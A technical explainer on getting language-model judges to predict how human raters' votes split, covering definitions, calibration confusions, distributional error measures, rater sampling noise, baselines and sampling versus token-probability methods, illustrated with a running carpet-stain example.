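# Eliciting human vote distributions from language model judges

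## What is a human vote distribution, and why ask a model judge for one?

A model judge is a language model that developers prompt to rate a text, label it, or choose the better of two answers. It stands in for human raters (also called annotators), who are slow and expensive when there are a million comparisons to make. A judge normally gives one verdict per item, but people often disagree about an item, and researchers have been trying to make judges estimate how people's opinions divide as well.

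Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a wool carpet. Answer A says in three sentences to blot the stain, rinse it with cold water, and dab on diluted vinegar. Answer B gives the same advice as a numbered list of nine steps, with a warning to try the vinegar on a hidden patch first. Of ten raters who see both answers, six pick B and four pick A. Each pick is a label, the pair of answers is the item, and the majority vote is B. The human vote distribution, or the split for short, is the share of votes each answer gets, which here is 60% for B and 40% for A.

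Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, define the split this way, as the number of raters who choose a label divided by the number who voted. But ten raters are only a sample, and we usually want the share in the rater population, meaning everyone whose views we want to predict. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, therefore set the target as the probability that a rater drawn at random from the population prefers B. Six out of ten is a rough estimate of that probability, and a larger sample of raters would generally give a more precise one.

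With more than two labels, the split becomes a list of shares. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, uses part of the ChaosNLI dataset in which 100 annotators labelled each of 3,113 sentence pairs according to whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, point out that a single "correct" label for such data hides how much support the other labels had. If people divide 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a judge that picks the label with 30% support is counted as just as wrong as one that picks the label with 10% support.

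### How a judge arrives at a verdict

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It writes by drawing one token from that distribution, adding it to the text and starting again (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). A verdict is also a next token, so if the prompt ends with "The better answer is", the model assigns some probability to "A" and some to "B".

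Those probabilities start out as raw scores, called logits, and a function called softmax turns them into numbers that add up to 1. With only two candidate tokens and logits z_A and z_B, the formula is

p(B) = e^(z_B/T) / (e^(z_A/T) + e^(z_B/T)).

T is the temperature, a setting that the developer chooses. Say the logit for "B" is one point higher than the logit for "A". The judge then picks B with probability 73% at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5, and 62% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, it picks B every time. Most judges run in roughly this last way, with the developer taking the most likely token and discarding the other probabilities. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) describes this practice as typical. A temperature of about 2.5 would turn the same logits into 60/40, but that match would come from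 the setting, so it would not be evidence about the raters.

Many judges also write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the verdict. The verdict token then depends on that reasoning as well as on the question. Once the judge has written a paragraph praising B's warning about vinegar, little probability remains for "A". Wang and colleagues compared prompting with and without a chain of thought on GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, and found that the spread of verdicts was narrower with one in every setting.

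### Three meanings of "how sure is the judge?"

A percentage from a judge can answer at least three questions, and authors often slide from one to another.

| Quantity | Question | Right answer for the carpet pair |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about its own verdict | If the same judge answered again, how often would it pick B? | The raters do not settle this |
| Confidence in the majority | How likely is it that most raters prefer B? | Close to 100% for a large group |
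| Estimate of the split | What share of raters prefer B? | 60% |

If the rater population is split exactly 60/40 in favor of B, then B wins a vote among 101 randomly chosen raters about 98% of the time, and almost never loses a vote among a thousand. A judge that reports near-certainty that most people prefer B is therefore right. But anyone who reads that number as the share of raters who prefer B will conclude that the raters are almost unanimous, and will overestimate that share by almost 40 points.

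The same confusion can also make an accurate predictor of the vote split look badly calibrated. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, considered an oracle that outputs the observed split for every item. Given a hundred items like the carpet pair, it would put 60% on B each time, and B would always be the majority label. The usual calibration test compares a predictor's confidence with how often it matches the majority. Here that is 60% against 100%, so the oracle would have a 40-point error even though its splits are exactly right. On actual ChaosNLI items, the oracle had a calibration error of 0.25. RoBERTa, a small text classifier from before the chatbot era, had a lower error of 0.14, although its predicted splits were well off.

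Measuring a judge's confidence in the majority label is a reasonable goal. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) wanted a judge to abstain whenever it was likely to disagree with most people, so they defined the human label as the one with the most votes and checked confidence against that. GPT-4-turbo, a strong judge at the time, matched the majority on 72% of the comparisons in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chatbot answers. Its token probabilities and its stated confidence both overestimated this agreement, with an average gap of about 22 points. The guarantee that Jung and colleagues then built covers only agreement with the majority, so a judge could satisfy it while treating a 60/40 vote split the same as a 95/5 split.

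*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) uses a coin that lands heads 60% of the time to explain why a judge's uncertainty about its own verdict need not match anything outside the model. Someone who wants to call the next toss correctly as often as possible should say heads every time, while someone who wants to report the odds should say 60%. Training that rewards a model for its best answer pushes it toward saying heads every time. A judge that picks B in all of a hundred runs may therefore be doing what its training encouraged, even if it could have reported a 60/40 split when asked for one. Wagner and Abend conclude that the sound way to get a probability from a model is to have it state the probability in its answer, though they concede that current models do not necessarily do this well.

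They also warn against treating a split as a probability of truth, an objection they direct at Baan and colleagues, among others. In their example, which draws on a 2022 survey of American adults, 10% of people say that the Earth is flat, but a well-informed model should not give the flat Earth a 10% chance. The objection is fair when a question has a factual answer. For the carpet pair, there is little to get right beyond what raters prefer. Even on the shape of the Earth, anyone who wants to know how people divide needs the 10% figure.

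The estimate of the split can also be more or less reliable, which adds another source of uncertainty. Lail separates real disagreement among the raters, which more ratings cannot remove, from the judge's uncertainty about how the raters are split, which more ratings can reduce. By this distinction, a judge that predicts 60/40 for a population divided 60/40 has made no error, even though the raters disagree.

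Lail tested whether a judge can state how far to trust its estimate. He asked the model gpt-5.6-terra to predict how 500 three-sided dice with known biases would fall, given written descriptions that ranged from useless to nearly complete. The model's stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100 with the useless descriptions, but only 15 with the nearly complete ones, when its predictions were almost perfect. The test covered one model and one prompt design, and used dice instead of people, but the reversal is large enough that stated confidence looks like a poor guide.

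### Why raters split

The four votes for A look the same in the tally but may have different causes. One voter may like short answers. Another may have pictured the user kneeling over a fresh stain, in which case nine steps are too many. The question leaves open whether the stain is fresh, so the item is ambiguous. A third voter may have clicked the wrong button.

Plank's *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses "human label variation" to mean plausible differences between raters' labels, which can arise because an item is ambiguous, a rater is unsure, raters genuinely disagree or several answers are right. The term excludes slips of attention. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) makes a similar distinction in statistical terms, between what different raters believe the label should be and how consistently each rater expresses that belief.

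*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, cites a finding that annotators contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time across four language tasks. A 60/40 split among ten people would presumably shift somewhat if the same people voted again next week. Xu and Jurgens trace disagreement to the text, the task and the raters. Task design alone can create disagreement, because a finer rating scale produces more variation than a yes-or-no label. They also ask whether the variation from each source is systematic or random, since only systematic variation gives a model a pattern to learn.

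Telling an annotator's error from a difference of opinion takes extra work. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators wrote a reason for each label, then judged in a second round whether their own and their colleagues' reasons made sense. One item received four contradiction labels and one entailment label. In the second round nobody upheld the entailment label, not even the annotator who chose it, so the dataset marks it as an error. If that annotator had stood by it, it would have counted as a minority view. Most datasets have no second round, so their vote splits mix errors and opinions in unknown proportions.

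For chatbot answers, at least, annotators seem to disagree mostly because their opinions differ. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) took samples of comparisons that divided annotators from two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and sorted them by hand according to the cause of disagreement. The most common cause was answer length, which played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Underspecified prompts accounted for about another fifth in each. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) attributes under 25% of such disagreements to pure annotation error.

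### What the split is good for

The most direct use is finding contested items. Ni and colleagues want judges to flag cases on which people are likely to disagree, so that a human can look at them. A judge that gives only verdicts cannot do this. On a leaderboard that counts wins, the carpet pair is a full win for B, the same as a pair on which all ten raters prefer B. Divided pairs are also common. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in over 30% of the examples across their two datasets. Judges still picked a winner on such pairs, which penalized chatbots that declined an unsafe request or asked what the user meant. Li and colleagues, in *Judging with Confidence*, would like a judge to distinguish a 50/50 topic from an 80/20 one, and both from a question with a certain answer.

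A single verdict also discards the votes of the four people who preferred A. This hardly matters for one question about carpets, but if the same 40% of people prefer brevity on every item, they are outvoted every time, and a chatbot trained on the results will be long-winded with everybody. The loss matters more for toxic language, where raters' backgrounds affect what they find offensive, and Xu and Jurgens note that majority labels can hide minority perspectives there. This information is often lost before any judge is involved. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, the major public preference datasets keep only one annotator's label or one consensus label for each item, so they contain no split to learn from.

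Collecting many ratings per item is also expensive. In the simulations of *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), a reliable comparison of two models on 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item under one common measure of error. Evaluators rarely collect the 25,000 ratings this requires. A judge that could predict how people's votes split would let them spend a smaller budget better. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests assigning more annotators to items that are likely to divide people and fewer to clear ones. Sampling arithmetic supports this, because estimating a 60/40 split takes about five times as many raters as estimating a 95/5 split to the same precision.

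Lail would instead collect ratings on items where the judge is uncertain about the split, because if it already has a 60/40 item right, more ratings of that item mostly confirm its prediction. In a test on ChaosNLI that sent a tenth of the items to raters, choosing items by estimated uncertainty about the split removed 83% more error than choosing them by total uncertainty. But simply picking the items with the fewest labels so far, without estimating uncertainty about the split, did about as well.

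### Ways of getting a split from a judge

The simplest way to get a vote distribution from a judge is repeated sampling, in which developers put the same question to the judge many times at a temperature above zero and count the verdicts. With a token-probability readout, they use the judge's probabilities for "A" and "B" as the distribution. For a verbalized distribution, they ask the judge how raters would divide, and it answers in percentages. Developers can also prompt a judge to answer as a particular person or a member of some group, then add up the votes of many such simulated raters. A panel uses several different models, each of which casts one vote on the item. Where human ratings are available, developers can use them to adjust the judge's output or internal activations without changing its parameters, or to train the judge to report the split.

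## How is a predicted split compared with the real one?

Suppose three judges forecast the vote on the carpet pair, where six of ten raters preferred answer B. They predict that 100%, 70% and 50% of raters will choose B. The 100% forecast is the worst. The other two are harder to rank. Both miss by 10 points, but of these two only the 70% forecast has the right winner. Researchers score such forecasts in several ways, and the choice of method can change which judge looks best.

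### Measures of distributional error

The simplest measure is the absolute difference between the predicted and real shares, which Ni and colleagues average over all items. With more than two labels, researchers usually add the differences for every label and halve the sum. The result, called total variation distance, is the share of votes that would have to change to turn one split into the other. If people divide 60/30/10 among three labels and the judge predicts 50/30/20, the distance is 0.10.

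Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence works with ratios instead of differences. If h_k is the human share for label k and p_k is the forecast, then

KL(h‖p) = Σ h_k log(h_k / p_k).

*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) describes KL divergence as the extra surprise to expect when the forecast is used in place of the human split. If ten people split 6 to 4, the divergence for the 70% forecast is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.3), or about 0.023. For the 100% forecast it is infinite, because that forecast gave no chance to the votes four people cast. Repeated sampling easily produces such forecasts, since ten identical verdicts come out as exactly 100%. Developers can replace the zero with a small number, but the result then depends heavily on the number they pick. The divergence is 1.18 for a forecast of 99% and 2.09 for a forecast of 99.9%,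 although the two are less than a percentage point apart.

Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids the infinity. It compares each split with the midpoint between them, m, and averages the two results:

JS(h, p) = ½ KL(h‖m) + ½ KL(p‖m).

For the 100% forecast, the midpoint is 80/20 and the divergence is 0.164, using natural logarithms. Many researchers take the square root of the divergence, called the Jensen–Shannon distance.

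| Measure | 100% for B | 70% for B | 50% for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference in shares | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| KL divergence, natural logs | infinite | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| JS divergence, natural logs | 0.164 | 0.0055 | 0.0051 |
| JS divergence, base 2 | 0.236 | 0.0079 | 0.0073 |
| JS distance, natural logs | 0.405 | 0.074 | 0.071 |
| JS distance, base 2 | 0.486 | 0.089 | 0.085 |
| Brier score against the shares | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
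| Brier score against single votes | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

None of these measures favors the 70% forecast for picking the right winner. KL and JS even put the 50% forecast slightly ahead.

On real data, different measures can rank the same two models in opposite orders. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI and tested the text classifiers of the time on it. On the items where people chose which of two hypotheses better explains a short story, the classifier ALBERT had a smaller JS distance than DistilBERT (0.22 against 0.31) but a KL divergence almost three times as large (2.96 against 1.03). Presumably ALBERT put almost no probability on some labels that many people chose, while DistilBERT spread its probability more evenly. It helps to report two measures, as *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) does with total variation and JS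 distance.

As the four JS rows in the table show, JS figures from different papers may not be comparable. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reports the divergence in base 2 (maximum 1). Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, report the square root of the divergence in natural logarithms (maximum 0.83). Both call their measure JSD. The same 100% forecast would get 0.24 in the first paper and 0.40 in the second, which a reader could easily mistake for a difference between judges. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) uses three versions in different tables, but labels them. For a single item, squaring a natural-log distance and dividing by 0.693 gives the base-2 divergence. This does not work for an average over many items, because the average of square roots is not the square root of the average.

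### Scores that reward honest forecasts

The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the forecast and the outcome over all labels. The outcome can be the human shares or a single vote, where the chosen label counts as 1 and the others as 0. On the carpet pair, six people chose B and four chose A, so even a perfect forecast of 60% scores 0.48 on average against single votes, because no one forecast can match all ten. Every forecast for this pair scores 0.48 higher against single votes than against the human shares, so the two versions rank judges in the same order.

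The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a judge gets its best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. Absolute difference lacks this property when few people vote. If 90% of the population prefers B and three raters vote, all three choose B 73% of the time, so the forecast with the smallest expected absolute error is 100%, not 90%. Under the Brier score, the best forecast is still 90%. Baan and colleagues list total variation distance among the proper scoring rules, which is right if the true split is available and nearly right with the 100 votes per item they had. With three raters, it gives overconfident judges an advantage. JS divergence has a milder form of the same problem. If a single rater votes on the carpet pair and the population splits 60/40 in favor of B, the best forecast under JS is about two-thirds for B.

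Earlier editions of a competition on learning from disagreement used cross-entropy, which equals KL divergence plus the entropy of the human split (a measure of how divided people are). Cross-entropy is proper, but its scores are hard to interpret because a perfect forecast of the carpet pair scores 0.673, about the same as a forecast of 51% for B on an item where everyone chose B. Rizzi, Leonardelli and colleagues (2024) found in *Soft metrics for evaluation with disagreements* that cross-entropy could give paradoxical results, and that Manhattan distance (total variation without the halving) behaved more intuitively for two labels. The 2025 edition, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), switched to Manhattan distance for unordered labels.

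Rating scales need something else, because on a scale from 1 to 5 some mistakes are worse than others. If every rater gives an answer a 4, a judge that forecasts all 5s is closer than one that forecasts all 1s, but both get a Brier score of 2. The ranked probability score uses the order. For a rating y on a scale with K steps, it is

RPS = Σ (F(k) − 1[y ≤ k])², summed over the first K − 1 steps,

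where F(k) is the predicted share of ratings at or below k, and the bracket equals 1 if the actual rating is at or below k and 0 otherwise. The forecast of all 5s scores 1 and the forecast of all 1s scores 3. Lyu and colleagues use this score for ordered ratings and the Brier score for unordered labels. For ordered scales, the 2025 competition used Wasserstein distance, which counts how many steps the votes would have to move and also gives 1 and 3 here.

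### Ranking items by how much they divide people

Someone deciding which items to send to a human reviewer needs to know which ones are contested, but the predicted percentages can be somewhat off. For this purpose, researchers measure how well the predictions rank items by disagreement, usually with a correlation across items.

For variance correlation, Ni and colleagues compute p(1 − p) from the human share and from the predicted share, then correlate the two lists. The variance is 0.24 for a 60/40 split, close to its maximum of 0.25, and 0.05 for a 95/5 split. Entropy correlation does the same with −Σ p_k log₂ p_k, which extends more naturally to several labels. The entropy is 0.97 bits for a 60/40 split and 0.29 bits for a 95/5 split.

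A judge can rank pairs of answers correctly by how divisive they are and still predict the vote shares badly, or the reverse. Suppose 95%, 80% and 60% of people prefer B on three pairs. A judge that forecasts 99%, 95% and 85% ranks the pairs correctly, with a variance correlation of 0.95, but its forecasts are off by an average of 15 points, and its 85% forecast makes the most divisive pair look nearly settled. A judge that forecasts 78% every time is off by only 12 points on average, but it is useless for finding contested items. Variance also ignores which answer people prefer, so a forecast of 40% for the third pair would have exactly the right variance but the wrong winner.

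Trained models can also improve on KL divergence without improving on entropy correlation. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) trained a small classifier, DeBERTa, on ChaosNLI. When trained on majority labels, it had a KL divergence of 0.226 from the human splits and an entropy correlation of 0.487. Kohli then applied label smoothing, which moves a fixed fraction of every training target away from the majority label and spreads it evenly over all labels. With a fraction of 0.2, the divergence improved to 0.175, but the correlation barely changed, at 0.483. Training on the actual human shares improved the divergence to 0.136 and the correlation to 0.643.

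Smoothing brings the predicted percentages closer to the real ones because the original classifier was overconfident on almost all items. But it softens every prediction equally, so it adds no information about which items divide people. If only KL divergence improves, the improvement could therefore come from lower confidence across all items.

### Why ordinary calibration measures fail

As the earlier carpet pair showed, a predictor of the exact human split fails the usual calibration test, which measures expected calibration error. Baan and colleagues argue that the measure's definition is flawed because it assumes each item has one correct label, so changing how the test groups items by confidence cannot fix it.

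A poor predictor can also have a low calibration error. In experiments by Baan and colleagues, the classifier RoBERTa picked the majority label on 74% of items. If it had reported 74% confidence on every item, its calibration error would have been zero, but its confidence would not have shown which items were contested. When Baan and colleagues adjusted RoBERTa's temperature to improve its calibration, the calibration error fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average total variation distance from the human split only fell from 0.26 to 0.22. The adjusted model made fewer badly wrong forecasts, but also fewer nearly exact ones.

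In Kohli's results too, the DeBERTa model trained on majority labels had a lower calibration error (0.036) than the one trained on human shares (0.098), even though the latter was closer to the human splits on every measure. Baan and colleagues propose instead comparing the forecast with the human votes item by item, using total variation distance, the difference in entropy, and whether the forecast ranks all the labels in the same order as the votes. I would add only that all three measures need many votes per item.

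### How much of the error comes from the raters?

Even a perfect judge will show some error, because only a sample of people vote. Let p_k be the share of the rater population that would choose label k, and let m independent raters vote. The observed share for label k has a variance of p_k(1 − p_k)/m. Summing over the labels gives (Σp_k − Σp_k²)/m, which equals (1 − Σp_k²)/m because the shares add up to 1. Li and colleagues, in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, write J for the average of 1 − Σp_k² over all items, so the expected squared error is J/m. They also use J/m to express a panel's error as a number of human raters.

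If the population divides 60/40 on the carpet pair, J is 1 − (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.48.

| Raters | Expected squared error | Typical error in the share for B | Chance that all raters agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.16 | 28 points | 28% |
| 5 | 0.096 | 22 points | 9% |
| 100 | 0.0048 | 5 points | practically zero |

If the true split is 60/40 and three raters vote on each item, a judge that forecasts 60% has an expected squared error of 0.16, and one that forecasts 50% has 0.18. Nearly all of this error comes from which raters happened to vote. This sampling noise adds the same amount to every judge's expected squared error, so it favors none of them, but detecting a difference of 0.02 takes many items. Evaluators can subtract an estimate of the noise, which for one item is (1 − Σh_k²)/(m − 1), where h_k are the observed vote shares and m is the number of raters. The divisor is m − 1 because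 a small group of raters tends to look more unanimous than the population.

Noise is a bigger problem when ranking items by disagreement. Kohli drew smaller groups from the 100 annotators of each ChaosNLI item and compared the entropy of their votes with the entropy of all 100. The correlation was 0.44 with three annotators, 0.74 with ten and 0.85 with twenty. On these items, a judge that predicted the 100-person entropy exactly would score about 0.44 if the test set had three raters per item. A reported correlation of 0.4 could therefore be poor or close to the best possible, depending on how many people rated each item.

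Most datasets have few raters per item. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) compared judges on 11 rating tasks in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Three of those tasks have only three ratings per item, and four, all from SummEval, have eight. Ni and colleagues took items from GoEmotions, the Gab Hate Corpus and HelpSteer2, and kept only those with at least four annotations.

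| Dataset | What raters judge | Raters per item | Typical error on a 60/40 item |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, or which hypothesis explains a story | 100 | 5 points |
| SummEval | Relevance, coherence, consistency and fluency of summaries | 8 | 17 points |
| GoEmotions | Emotions in a post | 4 or more, as selected by Ni and colleagues | up to 24 points |
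| Gab Hate Corpus | Whether a post is hate speech | 4 or more, same selection | up to 24 points |
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness of chatbot answers | 4 or more, same selection | up to 24 points |

ChaosNLI is by far the most precise of these, so many results rest on it, but its items are unusual. Nie and colleagues chose sentence pairs on which only three of five earlier annotators had agreed on a label. A judge that spreads its probability across the labels on every item will therefore score better there than on ordinary data. The new votes also showed that five labels can establish little. The majority label changed for 25% of the pairs from one source and 32% from the other. In a pilot with 50 new labels per pair, even pairs on which all five earlier annotators had agreed showed some disagreement, with an average entropy of 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the contested pairs from the same source.

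### What counts as a good score?

An average error of 12 points is hard to interpret without a baseline. One baseline always predicts an even split. Another always predicts the dataset average and is often much harder to beat. For example, in a dataset where nine out of ten posts are each labeled hate speech by 5% of raters and the tenth by 60%, the average is 10.5%. Always predicting 50% gives an average error of 41.5 points, while always predicting 10.5% gives an error of 9.9 points. A judge with an error of 12 points would therefore do worse than always predicting the average.

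Nie and colleagues included an even-split forecaster, and it beat all nine classifiers on the ChaosNLI pairs taken from the MNLI dataset. Its JS distance was 0.302, while the classifiers scored between 0.306 and 0.317. Those classifiers date from 2020 and learned from majority labels, so their failure is weak evidence about current judges, but it would have gone unnoticed without the even-split forecaster.

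A model's distance from the human votes can also be compared with the distance between two groups of humans. Nie and colleagues recruited a separate group to give another 100 labels each to 200 randomly chosen items from each part of the dataset. On the MNLI pairs, the new group's JS distance from the original votes was 0.07, so the classifiers had a lot of room for improvement. Humans can differ much more from each other on a harder task. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) reports a total variation distance of 0.57 between GPT-5's labels and those of human annotators, compared with 0.45 between the human annotators themselves and 0.75 between a randomized baseline and the humans. GPT-5's result is therefore much better than 0.57 would suggest on its own.

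*Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026) uses data on which passages readers highlight to argue for comparing a forecast with both a simple baseline and the best achievable score. Readers highlight more near the start of a text, so selecting the opening is a strong forecast. No forecaster can get a perfect score because the highlights come from a limited sample of readers.

When a human benchmark compares two groups of people, the second group should not include anyone from the first. Baan and colleagues drew 20 of the 100 votes on each item and compared them with all 100, including those 20. By the formula above, this overlap makes the expected squared error about a third smaller than it would be for 20 new people. The overlap hardly matters for RoBERTa, which was very far from the benchmark, but it could change the conclusion for a model that was close to it.

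A judge can also beat a second group of five raters without any special insight into people, so the second group's score is not an upper limit on performance. If each group has m raters, the expected squared error between the groups is 2J/m, because both are noisy. A judge that knew the population split would have half that error, J/m. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) instead estimates the best achievable score from half of the annotators and tests the classifier on the other half. A score clearly above that limit is taken as a sign of leaked test data, a mismatch in the test or a limit set too low, not of superhuman performance.

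### Are the votes the right target?

Under the ChaosNLI instructions, annotators who felt uncertain still had to pick the best category. An annotator who thought two labels were equally defensible cast only one vote, so the split does not distinguish that person from someone with a firm opinion.

Guerdan and colleagues argue that this matters when developers choose a judge. They compare forced choices, where a rater picks one label, with response sets, where a rater marks every label that could reasonably apply. Suppose that, when forced to choose, 40% of raters call each of two comments toxic and 60% call it not toxic. On the first comment, all the raters have firm views, so only 40% would mark "toxic" as a reasonable label. On the second, the 60% would accept either label, so all the raters would mark "toxic" as reasonable. A moderator who removes anything that most people could reasonably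 call toxic would remove only the second comment.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that a rater's response set, meaning all the labels the rater finds reasonable, cannot in general be recovered from forced choices. The exception is a task with an option for every case, such as a "maybe" for when both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. For other tasks, they recommend recording the share of raters who accept each label. These shares can add up to more than 100% because a rater can accept several labels. Error is the squared difference between the human and judge shares.

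One study tested eight commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It picked the judge that scored best on each measure, then checked how well that judge filtered content or estimated how common a property was. On a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh by agreement with forced choices. When the test used response sets, Mistral Small was the best judge, and Claude's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with human decisions than Mistral Small's.

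However, the human response sets in this experiment were simulated because the datasets contained only forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues assumed some probability that a rater who chose the negative label (such as "not toxic") would also accept the positive one, and varied it over the range they had measured in the models. When that probability was below about 0.2 to 0.3, KL divergence on forced choices selected judges almost as well as response sets did. A small sample could show how often real raters would mark a second label. In the simulation, about 100 paired ratings, each with both a forced choice and a response set, were enough to recover most of the benefit of response sets. For developers who have only forced choices, Guerdan and colleagues recommend KL divergence with the human split as the reference, though they favor the opposite direction in an appendix caption.

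Despite this objection, the vote split is the right target for predicting how people will vote when they have to choose. It becomes misleading when a developer reads the 40% as the share of people who would object to a decision.

### What repeated labels show about rater error

Adding raters reduces sampling noise but not the effect of careless voting. If one rater in ten clicks at random between two labels, an item on which all the others agree will settle at 95/5, however many people vote, while an item they split 60/40 will settle at 59/41. Random clicking therefore distorts the clearest items most, and a judge that correctly predicts unanimity on them will look overconfident.

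Nie and colleagues point out that agreement between raters cannot be used to check quality when the researcher wants to measure disagreement. For ChaosNLI, they instead mixed in items on which more than 95% of an earlier group had agreed, and blocked annotators who got fewer than 75% of these right. The remaining annotators' accuracy on such items levelled off at about 92%. Some of the other 8% may be sincere dissent, but a few percentage points of any ChaosNLI split are probably error.

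Ni and colleagues used a simpler filter for their most contested items, requiring at least two raters to disagree with the majority. If each of five raters makes a mistake 5% of the time on a clear item, 23% of such items will have at least one error, but only 2% will have two or more. The filter also excludes some items on which people really disagree. When 20% of the population dissents, a group of five contains exactly one dissenter 41% of the time, too few for the item to pass.

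Asking the same people again tests whether their answers are stable. A rater who switches from A to B has no stable preference between them, at least under those conditions, but may be torn rather than careless. A rater who misread the instructions will probably repeat the mistake and so look reliable. Guerdan and colleagues include rater error in an extended version of their model and work out when it changes the ranking of judges. In their simulations, errors unrelated to the judges' own mistakes made little difference. Errors that raters and a judge share, such as favoring whichever answer appears first, are more dangerous because the judge gets credit for predicting them.

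## Does the judge's own spread of verdicts match the human spread?

The simplest way to predict a human vote is to assume that people divide in the same proportions as the judge's own verdicts. If a judge picks answer B for the carpet question in seven runs out of ten, the prediction is that 70% of people prefer B. Developers can find the judge's proportions by sampling it repeatedly or by reading its token probabilities in a single run. Using either result to predict the vote assumes that the judge's verdicts vary on the questions that divide people.

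### How the two methods work

For repeated sampling, a developer writes a prompt that asks for one label, sets the temperature above zero, and sends the same prompt many times. A program matches each reply to a label and discards replies that match none. With K labels, the estimate for label j is

p̂(j) = n_j / (n_1 + … + n_K),

where n_j is the number of replies that chose label j. Pavlovic and Poesio (2024), in *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*, use this version. Lee, An and Thorne (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?*, divide by the total number of replies instead, so their shares add up to less than 1 if the judge sometimes gives no valid answer.

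For a token-probability readout, the developer sends the prompt once and finds the position in the reply where the verdict goes. The model's interface returns the logarithm of the probability, ℓ_t, for each of the likeliest tokens t at that position. The developer converts these back to probabilities, adds up the ones that stand for the same label, and divides by the total for all labels:

p̂(j) = S_j / (S_1 + … + S_K), where S_j = Σ e^(ℓ_t) over all tokens t that stand for label j.

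Suppose the judge gives 60% to "B", 6% to "B" with a space in front, 22% to "A", 2% to "A" with a space in front, and the remaining 10% to words such as "Both". The totals are 66% for B and 24% for A, so the estimate for B is 0.66/0.90, or 73%.

### When the two methods agree

Repeated sampling draws from exactly the distribution in the readout if the judge writes no reasoning, the temperature is 1 and each label is a single token. As the number of runs grows, each label's share of the verdicts approaches the probability that a single readout gives. For a judge that assigns B a probability of 73%, the typical error in the sampled share is 14 percentage points after ten runs, 4 after a hundred and 1.4 after a thousand.

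At another temperature T, the sampled shares approach p(j)^(1/T), rescaled to sum to 1. With two labels, changing T moves every item's shares toward or away from 50/50 but doesn't change how the items rank by closeness to 50/50. A higher temperature can therefore reduce distributional error for an overconfident judge, but it cannot improve the disagreement ranking.

Pavlovic and Poesio compared the methods on gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. They used 101 texts from each of three datasets in which people had marked abusive or offensive language, with ten runs per text at temperatures of about 0, 0.8 and 2. At each temperature, the two methods' average total variation distances from the human votes differed by at most 0.02. Temperature had little effect on the two datasets where most votes were unanimous. On the third, where only 42% of votes were unanimous, the error of repeated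 sampling fell from 0.26 near temperature 0 to 0.22 at temperature 2.

Repeated sampling and a single probability readout can give different results when the judge writes out its reasoning first. Suppose the reasoning favors B in 70% of runs, after which the judge gives B a probability of 98%. In the other 30%, the reasoning favors A and the judge gives B 5%. With repeated sampling and fresh reasoning each time, B's share of the verdicts approaches 0.7 × 98% + 0.3 × 5%, or about 70%. A readout after one piece of reasoning gives either 98% or 5%, depending on which argument the judge wrote. Developers can avoid this by averaging the readouts from several pieces of reasoning, which also approaches 70% and is less noisy than counting verdicts.

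### What more samples can fix

More runs give a more precise estimate of the judge's distribution, but they do not bring that distribution closer to people's. If q_k is the judge's true probability for label k, h_k is the share of the rater population that would choose it, and n is the number of runs, then

expected squared error = Σ(q_k − h_k)² + (1 − Σq_k²)/n.

Only the second term shrinks with more runs. For n randomly chosen people, the first term is zero, which leaves the J/n from the previous section. Li and colleagues extrapolate that the error of a panel of different models also levels off above zero. Here is the error for the carpet pair if the population splits 60/40 in favor of B and a judge gives B 95%.

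| Number of runs or raters | Error from sampling the judge | Error from asking people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.340 | 0.480 |
| 2 | 0.293 | 0.240 |
| 10 | 0.255 | 0.048 |
| 100 | 0.246 | 0.005 |
| Unlimited | 0.245 | 0 |

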